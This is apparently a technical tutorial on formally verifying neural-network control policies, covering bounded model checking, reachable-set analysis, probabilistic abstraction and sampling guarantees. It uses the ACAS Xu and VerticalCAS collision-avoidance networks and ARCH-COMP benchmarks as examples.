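*Bounded model checking* extends constraint solving to a fixed number of steps, k. Let Start(s) mean that s is a possible starting state and Bad(s) that s is unsafe. Let Next(s, a, s′) mean that action a can lead from s to s′. With π(s) for the policy's action in state s, the formula is

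Start(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, π(s₀), s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, π(sₖ₋₁), sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

where ∨ means "or". A solution is a complete sequence of states that begins in a permitted start and reaches a bad state within k steps. If the formula has no solution, no such sequence exists, and the policy is safe for k steps from every starting state. Unlike the calculations with Markov chains, this proof gives no probability. It treats everything that can happen alike, however unlikely it is.

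The formula contains a copy of the network for every step. A 100-second encounter with one ACAS Xu decision every two seconds needs 50 copies of a 300-unit network, or 15,000 units. Tools for single decisions were not designed for this. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old specification language could not express a property that applies the same network several times, which was one reason for replacing it in 2026.

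A proof for k steps does not cover step k + 1. *K-induction* can sometimes close this gap. It has two parts:

- Base case: no bad state occurs among the first k states from any permitted start.
- Induction step: no sequence of k safe states in a row, beginning anywhere at all, can continue to a bad state.

If the base case and the induction step both hold, the system is safe forever. The first k states are safe by the base case, so the next one is safe by the induction step, and so is every state after it.

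Suppose a drone moves up or down by exactly 1 m each second and must never touch the ground at 0 m. After each move, its controller orders it to climb if the height is 2 m or less and to descend otherwise. The state is the height and the current order, and the drone starts at 3 m with an order to descend.

With k = 1, the induction step fails. The state "at 1 m, descending" is safe because the drone has not hit the ground yet, but the next state is a crash. The drone never actually enters this state, because the controller would have ordered a climb on reaching 1 m. With k = 2, the induction step works. The second of two consecutive states must carry an order that the controller has just given, so a drone at 1 or 2 m is climbing, and a drone at 3 m or more descends no lower than 2 m. Either way, the next state is safe. The base case also holds, because the first two heights are 3 m and 2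 m.

The induction step can fail even when the system is safe, because k may be too small. For systems with continuous states, there may be no k for which the step succeeds.

### Passing sets of states forward

For longer runs, most verifiers replace the single large formula with a chain of small steps. They start with the set of all starting states, R₀. They bound the actions the network can choose anywhere in R₀, then bound the states those actions can lead to, which gives a new set, R₁. Repeating this gives R₂, R₃ and so on. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe up to the last step.

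Aircraft also keep moving between decisions. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 ft per second each get 2,400 ft closer in two seconds, while the zone that counts as an NMAC is only 1,000 ft across. A proof that covered only the moments of decision could miss a collision that happens between them, so a verifier for continuous motion has to bound the states in between too.

Verifiers cannot compute exact reachable sets for most realistic systems, and for nonlinear motion no algorithm can compute them in every case. Verifiers use over-approximations instead, and the errors accumulate. The simplest kind encloses each set in a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the true motion rotates a square set of states by 45° per step. The square stays the same size, but the smallest upright box around the tilted square has sides 1.41 times as long. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses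 it again. After ten steps, the box's sides are 32 times as long as the original square's, and its area is 1,024 times as large.

A set that is too large may also straddle the boundary between two of the network's advisories, and the verifier then has to follow the consequences of both, even if only one could occur.

The two main remedies are to handle several steps at once and to use more flexible shapes. In the example, two steps together make a 90° rotation, which turns the square onto itself, so a box drawn after every second step does not grow. A *star set* is a more flexible shape that describes its states as a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear limits on the weights. Rotating the centre and the vectors rotates the whole set exactly. Both remedies require more computation, and neither removes the error from nonlinear motion.

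### ACAS Xu in closed loop

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, applies star sets to the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop. It defines ten encounters in which the two aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the ownship receives a new advisory every two seconds. Its starting position can be anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 ft.

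This is harder than an ordinary control problem because the system switches between five networks depending on the previous advisory. If a set of states allows two advisories, the analysis has to follow each one separately. A method that pairs every set with every advisory would track 781,250 sets by the tenth step. Recording which advisory belongs to which set reduces this to 512.

Two verifiers, nnenum and NNV, both found the ownship safe in all ten encounters. An earlier method based on intervals had verified only 75% of the area when the intruder approached from the side. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. A computer could have simulated about half a million encounters from the same rectangle in 172 seconds, but the simulations would still have left gaps between their starting points.

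The faster result warrants a little more caution because nnenum saves time by replacing the nonlinear motion with a linear approximation fitted by simulation, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe no bound on that step's error. NNV instead encloses the nonlinear motion in an over-approximation. The advisory also differed between the two tools at one step in two of the encounters. In one of these, the tools' simulated paths differed by 243 ft on average in one direction, though the separations were large enough for this not to matter.

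The ten proofs cover a small part of what the system has to handle. They involve only 5 of the 45 networks, those for aircraft with no vertical separation. Nine of the ten encounters have both aircraft flying in roughly the same direction, since traffic rules normally keep opposing aircraft at different altitudes. Each proof also holds only for exact speeds, so the one for a head-on intruder at 600 ft per second does not apply at 610.

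### Which closed-loop problems the tools can solve

A second annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. The 2025 edition had five tools and twelve benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The networks had at most five hidden layers and about a thousand units, far fewer units than some networks that verifiers can handle one decision at a time.

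One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, the climb-and-descend system. The intruder starts about 130 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it, and 25 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The altitude gap must stay above 100 ft for ten seconds. Most tools could not handle every acceleration that the pilot might choose, so they modelled a pilot who either always picks the middle of the allowed range or always picks the value that brings the aircraft closest together.

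| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | safe | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

Three tools ran all eight cases and agreed on every one. The "worst" column uses the worst acceleration for the next second, but a gentler one might change the next advisory and leave a smaller gap later, so the column is still not a proof for all pilots.

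Two further benchmarks show how the approximation error builds up. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart, acting 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps. A tool called CORA verified it only after shrinking every side of the starting set to 40% of its length, and most other tools did not succeed. In the other, a small spacecraft approaches a larger one and has to keep below a speed limit that depends on the distance. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. No tool solved the full problem, and JuliaReach, another tool, succeeded only when the range of starting speeds was halved.

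Training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot navigation benchmark includes two networks for the same task, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of inputs at a time, so that small changes in the input have less effect. The verification tool CORA verified the ordinary network in 423 seconds and the one trained on sets in 2 seconds.

In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, tools also reached opposite results without either being wrong, because they modelled the timing of the same network's commands differently. The benchmark's controller updates its command 20 times a second and holds it constant in between. Four tools verified this system. A fifth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a run that breaks the requirement.

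Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, kept the same twelve benchmarks for the following year, with four tools taking part.

### Working backwards from the bad states

An analysis can also work backward from a target, such as a collision. The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system can reach that target within a certain number of steps. Computing this set is difficult because a network that maps states to actions is not easily inverted.

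*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions. To prove safety over 50 steps, for example, its method computes forward sets for 47 steps from the starting states and backward sets for 3 steps from the bad ones. The system is safe if no forward set contains a bad state and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set.

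The method must approximate backward sets differently for different properties. To prove that a system avoids a collision, it uses an over-approximation that includes every state from which a collision *may* happen. Including a few harmless states as well does not invalidate the proof. To prove that a system reaches its goal, the method uses an under-approximation that includes only states from which the system *must* arrive whatever the disturbances, because a single wrong state would make the proof unsound.

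The first estimate of a backward set is usually far too large because it allows for every state in the system's operating range. FABRIC repeats the calculation using that estimate as the new, smaller range. On a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, this made the set about 200 times smaller.

Whether the combination saves time depends on the problem. For a simple car model and the largest of three networks, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoids the bad states and 385 to prove that it reaches its goal. On an easy benchmark, a cart on a spring, the backward analysis only added time, and a proof that took 2 seconds with forward analysis alone took 6 or more. For the rotating aircraft, FABRIC was up to 1.75 times faster at proving that it avoids the bad states, but proving both properties took about twice as long as a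 single forward run, which covers both.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers have to find out whether the controller is really unsafe and, if it is, change it. Blocking the last action before an accident is often too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop in time. Retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a failed proof to find where to change the controller. Their controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The method, ReachECO, traces sets of states forward until one leads to danger, then looks for other actions that would keep that set safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches again, looking one step further ahead. Once it has a safe continuation for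 every failure, a solver searches for a single controller that fits them all, changing only the cells concerned.

The team repaired five trained cruise controllers, which have to avoid hitting a car in front. Given only a definition of a collision, ReachECO took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. Fine-tuning the original controllers with a method designed for such requirements did not make any of them completely safe, even in simulation. Repair also raised the average training reward, a measure of performance, from 2,434 to 3,861.

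The method also certified three controllers for the spacecraft docking task, none of which was the network that the tools in the 2025 competition failed to verify. Because these controllers are divided into cells, the action is exact in each cell, which removes one source of approximation error.

In the third experiment, a controller for a small car behaved safely in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair removed a rare fault or only an artefact of the over-approximation. Both are plausible, because if 0.1% of runs were unsafe, 1,000 runs would still miss the fault more than a third of the time.

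### After the horizon

A bounded proof covers only the time up to its last step, which may come before the dangerous moment. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the analysis begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and lasts ten seconds, so it stops 15 seconds before they lose it. It therefore doesn't show whether the three cases marked "safe" end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The five violations are not NMACs, because the aircraft are still far apart horizontally when the altitude gap closes.

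Extending the horizon to the end of the encounter would answer the question, if the reachable sets stay small enough. This works for tasks that end on their own. Kresse and colleagues' docking proofs cover the time until the spacecraft has docked, and their definition of safety assumes nothing goes wrong afterwards.

A controller that runs indefinitely needs a different argument. Two options are k-induction and a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be positive in all starting states and negative in all bad ones, and no step under the policy may take it from positive to negative. Checking a single step from every state with a positive value is then enough to prove that the controller never reaches a bad state. Such a function is hard to find. Developers often train a second neural network to serve as one, and Marzari and colleagues point out that this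 network needs verifying too.

Reachable sets can also prove safety over unlimited time. If the newest set lies entirely within the previous one, further steps reach no new states, so the system stays inside that previous set forever. All the repaired cruise controllers reached this point within 200 steps, so they are safe for all time in the model, which assumes that the car in front never changes its speed.

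## How can a neural network policy be turned into a finite model?

Reachable sets cover continuous states but don't include probabilities. Katz and colleagues point out that when a model allows two aircraft a range of accelerations, some combination of them is likely to cause a collision, so the analysis marks the whole system as unsafe. Probabilistic model checking would weight that combination by its small probability, but it needs a finite list of states.

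A *finite-state abstraction* is a finite model whose states each stand for a region of the original, continuous state space. Each region contains infinitely many states, which may lead to different actions and outcomes, so the abstraction has to allow for all of them. If it does, the probability of failure computed on the finite model is at least as high as the true probability in the original model.

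### From states to cells

Katz and colleagues explain their method with a small invented world. An agent moves around a square with a pit in the middle and a goal in the upper right corner. It can try to go up, down, left or right, but the ground is slippery. The agent moves one unit each time, with a 70% probability of going in the chosen direction and 10% for each of the other three. A neural network picks the direction from the agent's exact position, and the task is to bound the probability that the agent falls into the pit.

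The method has four steps:

1. Divide the square into rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, run a network verifier to list every action that the network might choose anywhere inside it. In the bottom left cell, for example, the network goes right from some positions and up from others, so the list contains both.
3. Give every cell that overlaps the pit a probability of 1, and every other cell a probability of 0 to begin with.
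4. Update the other cells repeatedly until the numbers settle. Each update assumes the worst action on the cell's list and, for each direction in which the agent might move, the worst cell in which it might land.

Let P(c) be the bound for cell c, A(c) its list of actions, and pᵢ(a) the probability of outcome i under action a. Let Cᵢ(c, a) be the set of cells that outcome i can reach from anywhere in c. Then

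P(c) = max over a in A(c) of [ Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′) ]

This is the reachability recursion for a Markov chain with two maximums added, one for the action and one for the next cell.

Suppose that the network might choose up or right in a certain cell, and that the cells one unit away have these bounds so far:

| Movement | Bounds of the cells it might reach | Worst |
|---|---|---|
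| Up | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Down | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Left | 0 | 0 |

A movement can end in two cells because the agent may start anywhere in its current cell. Choosing up gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.101. Choosing right gives 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.221. The cell's new bound is the larger value, 0.221, even if the network chooses right only in a tiny corner of the cell.

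### Why the result is an upper bound

Induction on the number of steps proves that the bound holds for every position in the cell. With no steps left, an agent has failed only if it is in the pit, and every cell that overlaps the pit has value 1.

If the bounds are correct for k − 1 steps, they are also correct for k steps. At any position in a cell, the network's action is on the cell's list because the verifier is sound. Each outcome of that action takes the agent to a position in one of the cells that the update considers, so the remaining risk there is no higher than the worst bound among those cells. The sum of these worst bounds, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, is therefore at least the true risk. Taking the maximum over all the actions on the list cannot lower it.

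The proof needs a sound verifier and a region of possible next positions large enough to include every position that could be reached. If the verifier missed an action that the network takes in a small part of a cell, the bound could be too low. Sampling positions in each cell to list the actions would lose the guarantee, because the samples could miss such an action. Katz and colleagues also limit their method to models in which each action has a finite number of outcomes, such as the nine in their aircraft model.

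### Why large cells give useless bounds

The bound can be far too high because the method assumes both the worst action everywhere in a cell and the worst next cell. The second assumption mattered more for aircraft.

Suppose the altitude gap between two aircraft shrinks by 10 ft per second and each cell covers 100 ft. A gap in the cell from 200 to 300 ft will be between 190 and 290 ft one second later. This range overlaps the cell from 100 to 200 ft, so the method assumes the gap could now be anywhere in that cell. After another second, by the same reasoning, the gap could be in the cell from 0 to 100 ft, where an NMAC is possible. The finite model reaches this cell in two seconds, although the real aircraft would need at least ten.

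Smaller cells reduce this error, and dividing cells to get a better bound is called *refinement*. Making every cell small would take too long, so Katz and colleagues refine only where it helps. Before computing any probabilities, their program starts with one cell covering the whole state space and splits every cell in which the network might give more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. Cells stay large where the network always gives the same advisory and become small along the boundaries between advisories.

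The program saves time by first evaluating the network at the corners of a cell. If the network's action differs between corners, the program splits the cell without running the verifier. If the action is the same at every corner, the verifier still has to check the interior. Building the cells this way for the full aircraft problem took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

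The program splits cells again while it computes the probabilities. It splits a cell if one outcome could lead to cells with very different bounds. In the table above, a move to the right could lead to a bound of 0.05 or 0.30, a difference of 0.25, so the program would split that cell if the threshold were 0.1. It also splits a cell if the possible actions there differ widely in risk. Every set of cells gives a valid upper bound once the values have converged, so engineers can stop refining when the bound is low enough or when they run out of computing time.

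### The results for VerticalCAS

Katz and colleagues first tried the method on a reduced version of VerticalCAS. The intruder always descended at 90 ft per second, a difficult case because the approximation errors were largest at high vertical rates. The table gives the highest bound for any cell with 40 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Refinement during the calculation | Cells | Time | Bound on NMAC probability |
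|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Split if next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Split if they differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Split if they differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, and split if actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The networks and the aircraft model are the same in every row, so the fall from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from better approximation. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. The run in the last row took four times as long as the one before it and lowered the bound by only 12%, probably because the first round of splitting had already dealt with most cells that contain several actions. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

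In the full problem, the intruder's vertical rate also varies, and solving it took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound was 0.0473 with both aircraft in level flight, 0.0462 with the ownship climbing at 60 ft per second and the intruder level, and 0.0437 with both climbing at that rate.

The highest bound for any starting state was 0.0605. In that state, the intruder is about 660 ft below the ownship and descending at about 78 ft per second, while the ownship descends at almost 100 ft per second. If neither changed its rate, the ownship would reach the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds. This is an extreme encounter, since 100 ft per second (6,000 ft per minute) is the steepest descent the model includes.

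To see how much of the bound was approximation error, Katz and colleagues compared it with simulations, running 1,000 from each of various starting points, and with probabilities computed for the lookup table that the networks imitate. In level flight, the bound stayed close to both, which suggests that most of the risk in the bound comes from the model rather than from approximation error.

In the response model, the ownship accelerates up or down at one-third g two-thirds of the time even without an alert, and after an alert it sometimes accelerates in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues call this model conservative and plan to try others.

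Early on, the analysis also exposed an error in the limits used to generate the policy. The paper notes that the error might otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### A probability per encounter

The figure of 0.0605 applies to a single encounter, which begins in the worst possible state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Aviation safety targets often count events per flight hour instead. Converting one into the other requires two more quantities:

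NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × average NMAC probability per encounter

The study provides neither. If an aircraft had one encounter of this kind every 1,000 flight hours, a bound of 0.0605 would allow up to 6 NMACs per 100,000 hours. With one encounter every 100,000 hours, it would allow up to 6 per 10 million hours. Both results would probably be far too high, because the calculation uses the worst starting state for every encounter. A better estimate would need data on how often encounters begin in each state, and would have to account for the many NMACs that do not end in a collision.

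Bounds per encounter are not always comparable either. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou computed a highest NMAC probability of 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ for an early ACAS X table, almost 90 times lower than 0.0605. This difference does not show which system is safer, because they assumed different pilot behaviour, a narrower range of altitudes and a different set of advisories. Their figure was also an estimate on a grid, with no guarantee that it was an upper bound.

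### Policies that choose at random

Listing the possible actions in each cell works for a network that always takes its highest-scoring action, but fails for many policies trained by reinforcement learning, which choose at random with probabilities that depend on the state. Such a policy usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so every cell's list would contain every action. Verifying the policy would then mean assuming that it always takes the worst one.

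Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that a learned cruise controller accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on where in the cell the car is, and otherwise brakes. Accelerating leads to a cell with a failure bound of 0.2, and braking leads to one with a bound of 0.01. The worst case within the interval is

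0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.086

A list of actions without probabilities would give a bound of 0.2.

The soundness argument is almost the same as for cells with lists of actions. The policy's true probabilities lie within the intervals, so the worst choice of probabilities within them gives a failure probability at least as high as the true one. The printed proof in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains a small error here, because it uses the upper end of every interval at once. In the example, the upper ends are 0.4 and 0.9, which cannot be the probabilities of two alternatives because they add up to 1.3. The theorem still holds, because using the policy's true probabilities at this step repairs the proof.

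To find the intervals, the program computes the highest and lowest scores that the network can give each action within a region, and converts these scores into bounds on the probabilities. If an interval is too wide, the program samples 1,000 points from the region, looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and splits the region there.

Bacci and Parker begin with the starting states and add only the regions that the policy can reach from them, whereas Katz and colleagues divide up the whole state space in advance. Bacci and Parker had already used this approach in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for policies that do not choose actions at random. The controllers in that paper had a fault that executed an action twice with probability 20%. An ordinary Markov decision process was enough in that case because the fault probability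 was the same everywhere. For a pendulum and a horizon of 7 steps, the model grew to about 225,000 states after refinement.

In the 2022 experiments, the bound depended strongly on the shape of the regions. When a ball had to keep bouncing for 20 steps, the analysis gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure with rectangular regions. With octagonal regions and the same settings, it proved that this probability is 0. Octagons have slanted sides, so they fit diagonal boundaries more closely. For a cruise controller over 7 steps, the bound ranged from 0.62 to 0.031 for the same network. The lowest bound used octagons and narrower intervals, and took 152 minutes to compute, compared with 29 minutes for the highest.

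The cruise control result also shows how little a short horizon may cover. The car in front travels at 28 m/s, and the controlled car starts 3 to 10 m behind it at 26 to 32 m/s. The controlled car can brake at only 1 m/s². If it starts at 32 m/s, it needs 4 seconds of full braking to slow to 28 m/s, and it gets 8 m closer in that time. If it also starts only 3 m behind, it will hit the car in front whatever the policy does. The bound of 0.031 can be correct only because the 7 steps end before the crash.

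Intervals can also express uncertainty about the environment. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds them from recorded trajectories when the probability distribution of the disturbances is unknown. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) computes a new controller with guarantees, using only a simulator whose equations may be hidden. When the intervals come from samples, the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative by chance.

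### Regions defined by yes-or-no questions

*Predicate abstraction* groups together states that have the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as "is x + y at most 1?" Each group is one abstract state. Ten predicates can define up to 1,024 abstract states, however many variables the system has, so the size of the model depends on how many predicates the proof needs.

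Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, start with a single predicate, which separates the unsafe states from the rest. Their program computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstract model. If this is below the required limit, the policy is safe. If it is above the limit, the program collects the abstract paths responsible and checks whether they correspond to anything the real system can do. There are three ways in which they may not:

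- The rules of the system do not allow one of the paths.
- The rules allow the path, but the network would choose a different action somewhere along it.
- Each path is possible, but no single starting state allows all of them.

The last case arises only with probabilities. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.2, and two paths from the same abstract state each lead to failure with probability 0.15. Their combined probability of 0.3 seems to exceed the limit. But if one path is possible only when x is 1 and the other only when x is 5, the probability of failure from either real starting state is only 0.15. The program then adds a predicate such as "x is at most 1" to separate the two starting states, and tries again. This cycle is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

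The result has no time limit, whereas Bacci and Parker's experiments covered horizons of 6 to 20 steps. The method can also produce lower bounds. If a set of paths to failure turns out to be real, the failure probability must be at least their total probability. An engineer can then tell a dangerous policy from a poor approximation, which is not possible with an upper bound alone.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of a network and a planning task, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. They added random events that could cause failures, such as blocks falling onto the table. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

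The program finished 16 of the 32 cases. For one network that stacks four blocks, it placed the failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19 in about two hours. In ten of the finished cases, the failure probability was at least 0.95. In another ten cases, the program ran out of time or memory after showing only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1. None of the upper bounds was below 0.19, so the experiments do not show how well the method works for the very small probabilities that matter in aviation.

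A loose limit can take less time to prove than a tight one. For another four-block network, it took 399 seconds to prove that the failure probability was at most 0.5 and 805 seconds to prove that it was at most 0.3.

Standard probabilistic model checkers did much worse on the same tasks. Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the input languages of five tools, including PRISM and Storm, so the tools had to carry out the network's arithmetic as part of the model. Only Storm solved any case, and it solved just one, in 180 seconds, while the new method needed less than 80. The comparison left out Gross and Spieker's approach, which runs the network outside the model checker and records only its actions. That approach might do better, although Vinzent and colleagues consider these state spaces too large to list in full.

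Their method so far handles only integer variables with fixed limits. They leave continuous variables, such as an aircraft's altitude, to future work.

### The cost of each additional input

State-space explosion affects all these methods. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, a uniform grid has 100 million cells for four variables and 100 trillion for seven, which is how many variables ACAS Xu uses to describe a horizontal encounter. Evaluating the network at every corner of a cell also becomes harder, because a cell has 16 corners with four inputs, 128 with seven and more than a million with 20. Katz and colleagues conclude that their method will not scale to inputs such as camera images.

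Refinement often avoids this worst case, because control policies tend to output the same action over large regions. It helps less when a policy's decision boundaries run through most of the state space, because most of the cells then have to be small.

Policies with memory are harder to convert because their next action depends on past observations, so each state of the finite model has to include the memory's contents. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. The abstraction may also include memory contents that no real sequence of observations could produce, which leads to false alarms.

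### Replacing the network with decision trees

Engineers can also train a simpler policy to imitate the network, then verify and deploy the simpler policy instead. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues did this with groups of decision trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x is below 1.3, and outputs a number. The policy adds up the numbers from each action's trees and takes the action with the highest total.

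Trees are easier to analyse than networks because each split compares one variable with a fixed value. A tree therefore divides the state space into boxes and has a constant output in each. A tool called Veritas searches these boxes efficiently, but it accepts only limits on single variables, and predicate abstraction also needs conditions that combine variables, such as x + y ≤ 1.

Jain and colleagues express such conditions as additional trees. To check whether the policy ever takes a certain action while the condition holds, they add trees that subtract a penalty from that action's total wherever the condition fails. The penalty is so large that the action cannot have the highest total there, so if Veritas finds a state in which the action does have the highest total, the condition must hold in that state.

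One of their test problems comes from logistics at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive on Beluga transport planes, often in a different order from the one the factory needs, and wait on a limited number of racks. The policy decides where the parts go, and a state is unsafe if every rack is full. The verification gives a yes-or-no answer, with no probabilities.

On most of the planning tasks, the trees chose the same action as the network in nearly every state and performed about as well. The exception was the Beluga problem, where good tree policies were sometimes hard to train. Verifying the trees was usually faster than verifying the network, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the program proved the trees safe, sometimes within seconds, while the analysis of the original network had not finished after 12 hours.

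A proof about the trees does not apply to the network they imitate. Jain and colleagues also trained trees to copy two networks that steer a small robot, one of which could drive it into a wall. The trees that copied this network were safe because they made the robot turn at the last step. Nothing in the training had encouraged this, and Jain and colleagues call it a coincidence.

It is uncertain whether decision trees would suit aircraft collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues report that in earlier work by Julian and others, neural networks performed better than trees on this problem and needed much less storage.

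## Does a proof cover situations that were never tested?

Whether a proof covers an untested situation depends on what is new about it. If the situation is an untested state inside the model, a sound proof covers it. A proof can also cover a changed parameter, but only within a range that the engineers chose in advance. For a new environment, engineers usually have to rely on samples of similar environments, which give a statistical guarantee. If the model cannot represent the situation, proofs about the model do not apply.

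### A state that no test visited

Suppose engineers simulated altitude gaps of 290 and 310 ft but never 300 ft. If all three gaps lie in one cell of the finite model that Katz and colleagues build, the collision bound for that cell holds at all three. The verifier works from the network's weights, so the bound accounts for any bad action the network would take at 300 ft, whether or not that state appeared in training.

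Even a very large number of tests can miss a small fault. If a policy goes wrong in one millionth of the state space, a million random tests would all miss that region with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A sound verifier cannot miss it, although the verifier may run out of time or return a bound too loose to use.

### A parameter with a new value

A proof can cover a changed parameter if the model gives the parameter a range instead of a single value. In the example of two aircraft in conflict, the probability of ever colliding was 0.0110 when the conflict persisted from one step to the next with probability *p* = 0.09, and 0.02 when *p* was 0.50. If the model allows any *p* between these values, the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.02 for all of them, including values that were never tested.

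The wider range weakens the bound. If *p* is 0.09 after all, 0.02 overstates the risk by 82%. If *p* is 0.60, the proof does not apply, because the true probability of a collision is 0.025.

The bound becomes looser still when several probabilities depend on the same parameter. Suppose a drone has to fly through two gaps between buildings, and the wind blows steadily from the left or from the right. A left wind makes the first gap dangerous, and a right wind makes the second gap dangerous. An interval MDP stores a separate range for each gap:

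| Probability of a crash | Wind from the left | Wind from the right | Interval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Second gap | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Whole flight, worst case | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.19 |

The true risk is 0.109 whichever side the wind blows from. The interval model gives 0.19 because it allows both gaps to be dangerous on the same flight, which would require wind from both sides at once.

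This can also change what the drone does. Suppose a detour has a crash probability of 0.15 in any wind. A planner using the interval model chooses the detour, because 0.15 is less than 0.19. The guarantee is correct, but the drone takes a longer and more dangerous route.

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, criticise the assumption of independence because the weather in one part of a valley is related to the weather in the next. Once these dependencies are included, finding a policy that accounts for every possible value is NP-hard. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) makes the problem more tractable by replacing the exact set of possible models with a series of simpler sets, each of which still gives a sound guarantee. More detailed sets give tighter results but take longer to solve. On standard benchmarks, the method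 estimated the uncertainty much more tightly than separate intervals did.

Even with a perfect calculation, a single policy that has to work for every value in the range will be somewhat cautious. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives the example of a drone that could take a short route past obstacles in light wind. A policy that also has to be safe in strong wind may always take a longer route through open space. A policy with memory can sometimes do better, for example by choosing a route based on how far the wind has pushed the drone, but it is harder to verify.

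### A new environment of a known kind

One or two parameters cannot describe a forest, and engineers may be unable to define a range that includes every forest a drone might meet. They may still be able to sample forests at random, for example from a simulator, and check the policy in each.

Let *e* be the share of all forests from this source in which the policy fails. A randomly drawn forest causes no failure with probability 1 − *e*, so *N* independent forests all cause no failure with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. Suppose the engineers want to claim that *e* is below 1%. If the claim is false, *e* is at least 0.01, and the probability of a clean record is at most 0.99^*N*. The engineers choose *N* so that this probability is no more than some small number *b*:

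(1 − e)^N ≤ b

For *e* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.01, *N* must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 = 458.2. So if the policy succeeds in all 459 sampled forests, we can say with 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of forests. The table gives the number of samples without a failure needed for other values of *e* and *b*.

| Failure share below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
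| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of samples needed, but showing that the failure share is ten times smaller takes about ten times as many. If one of the samples fails, the engineers need 662 in total instead of 459 to support the same claim, and they have to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

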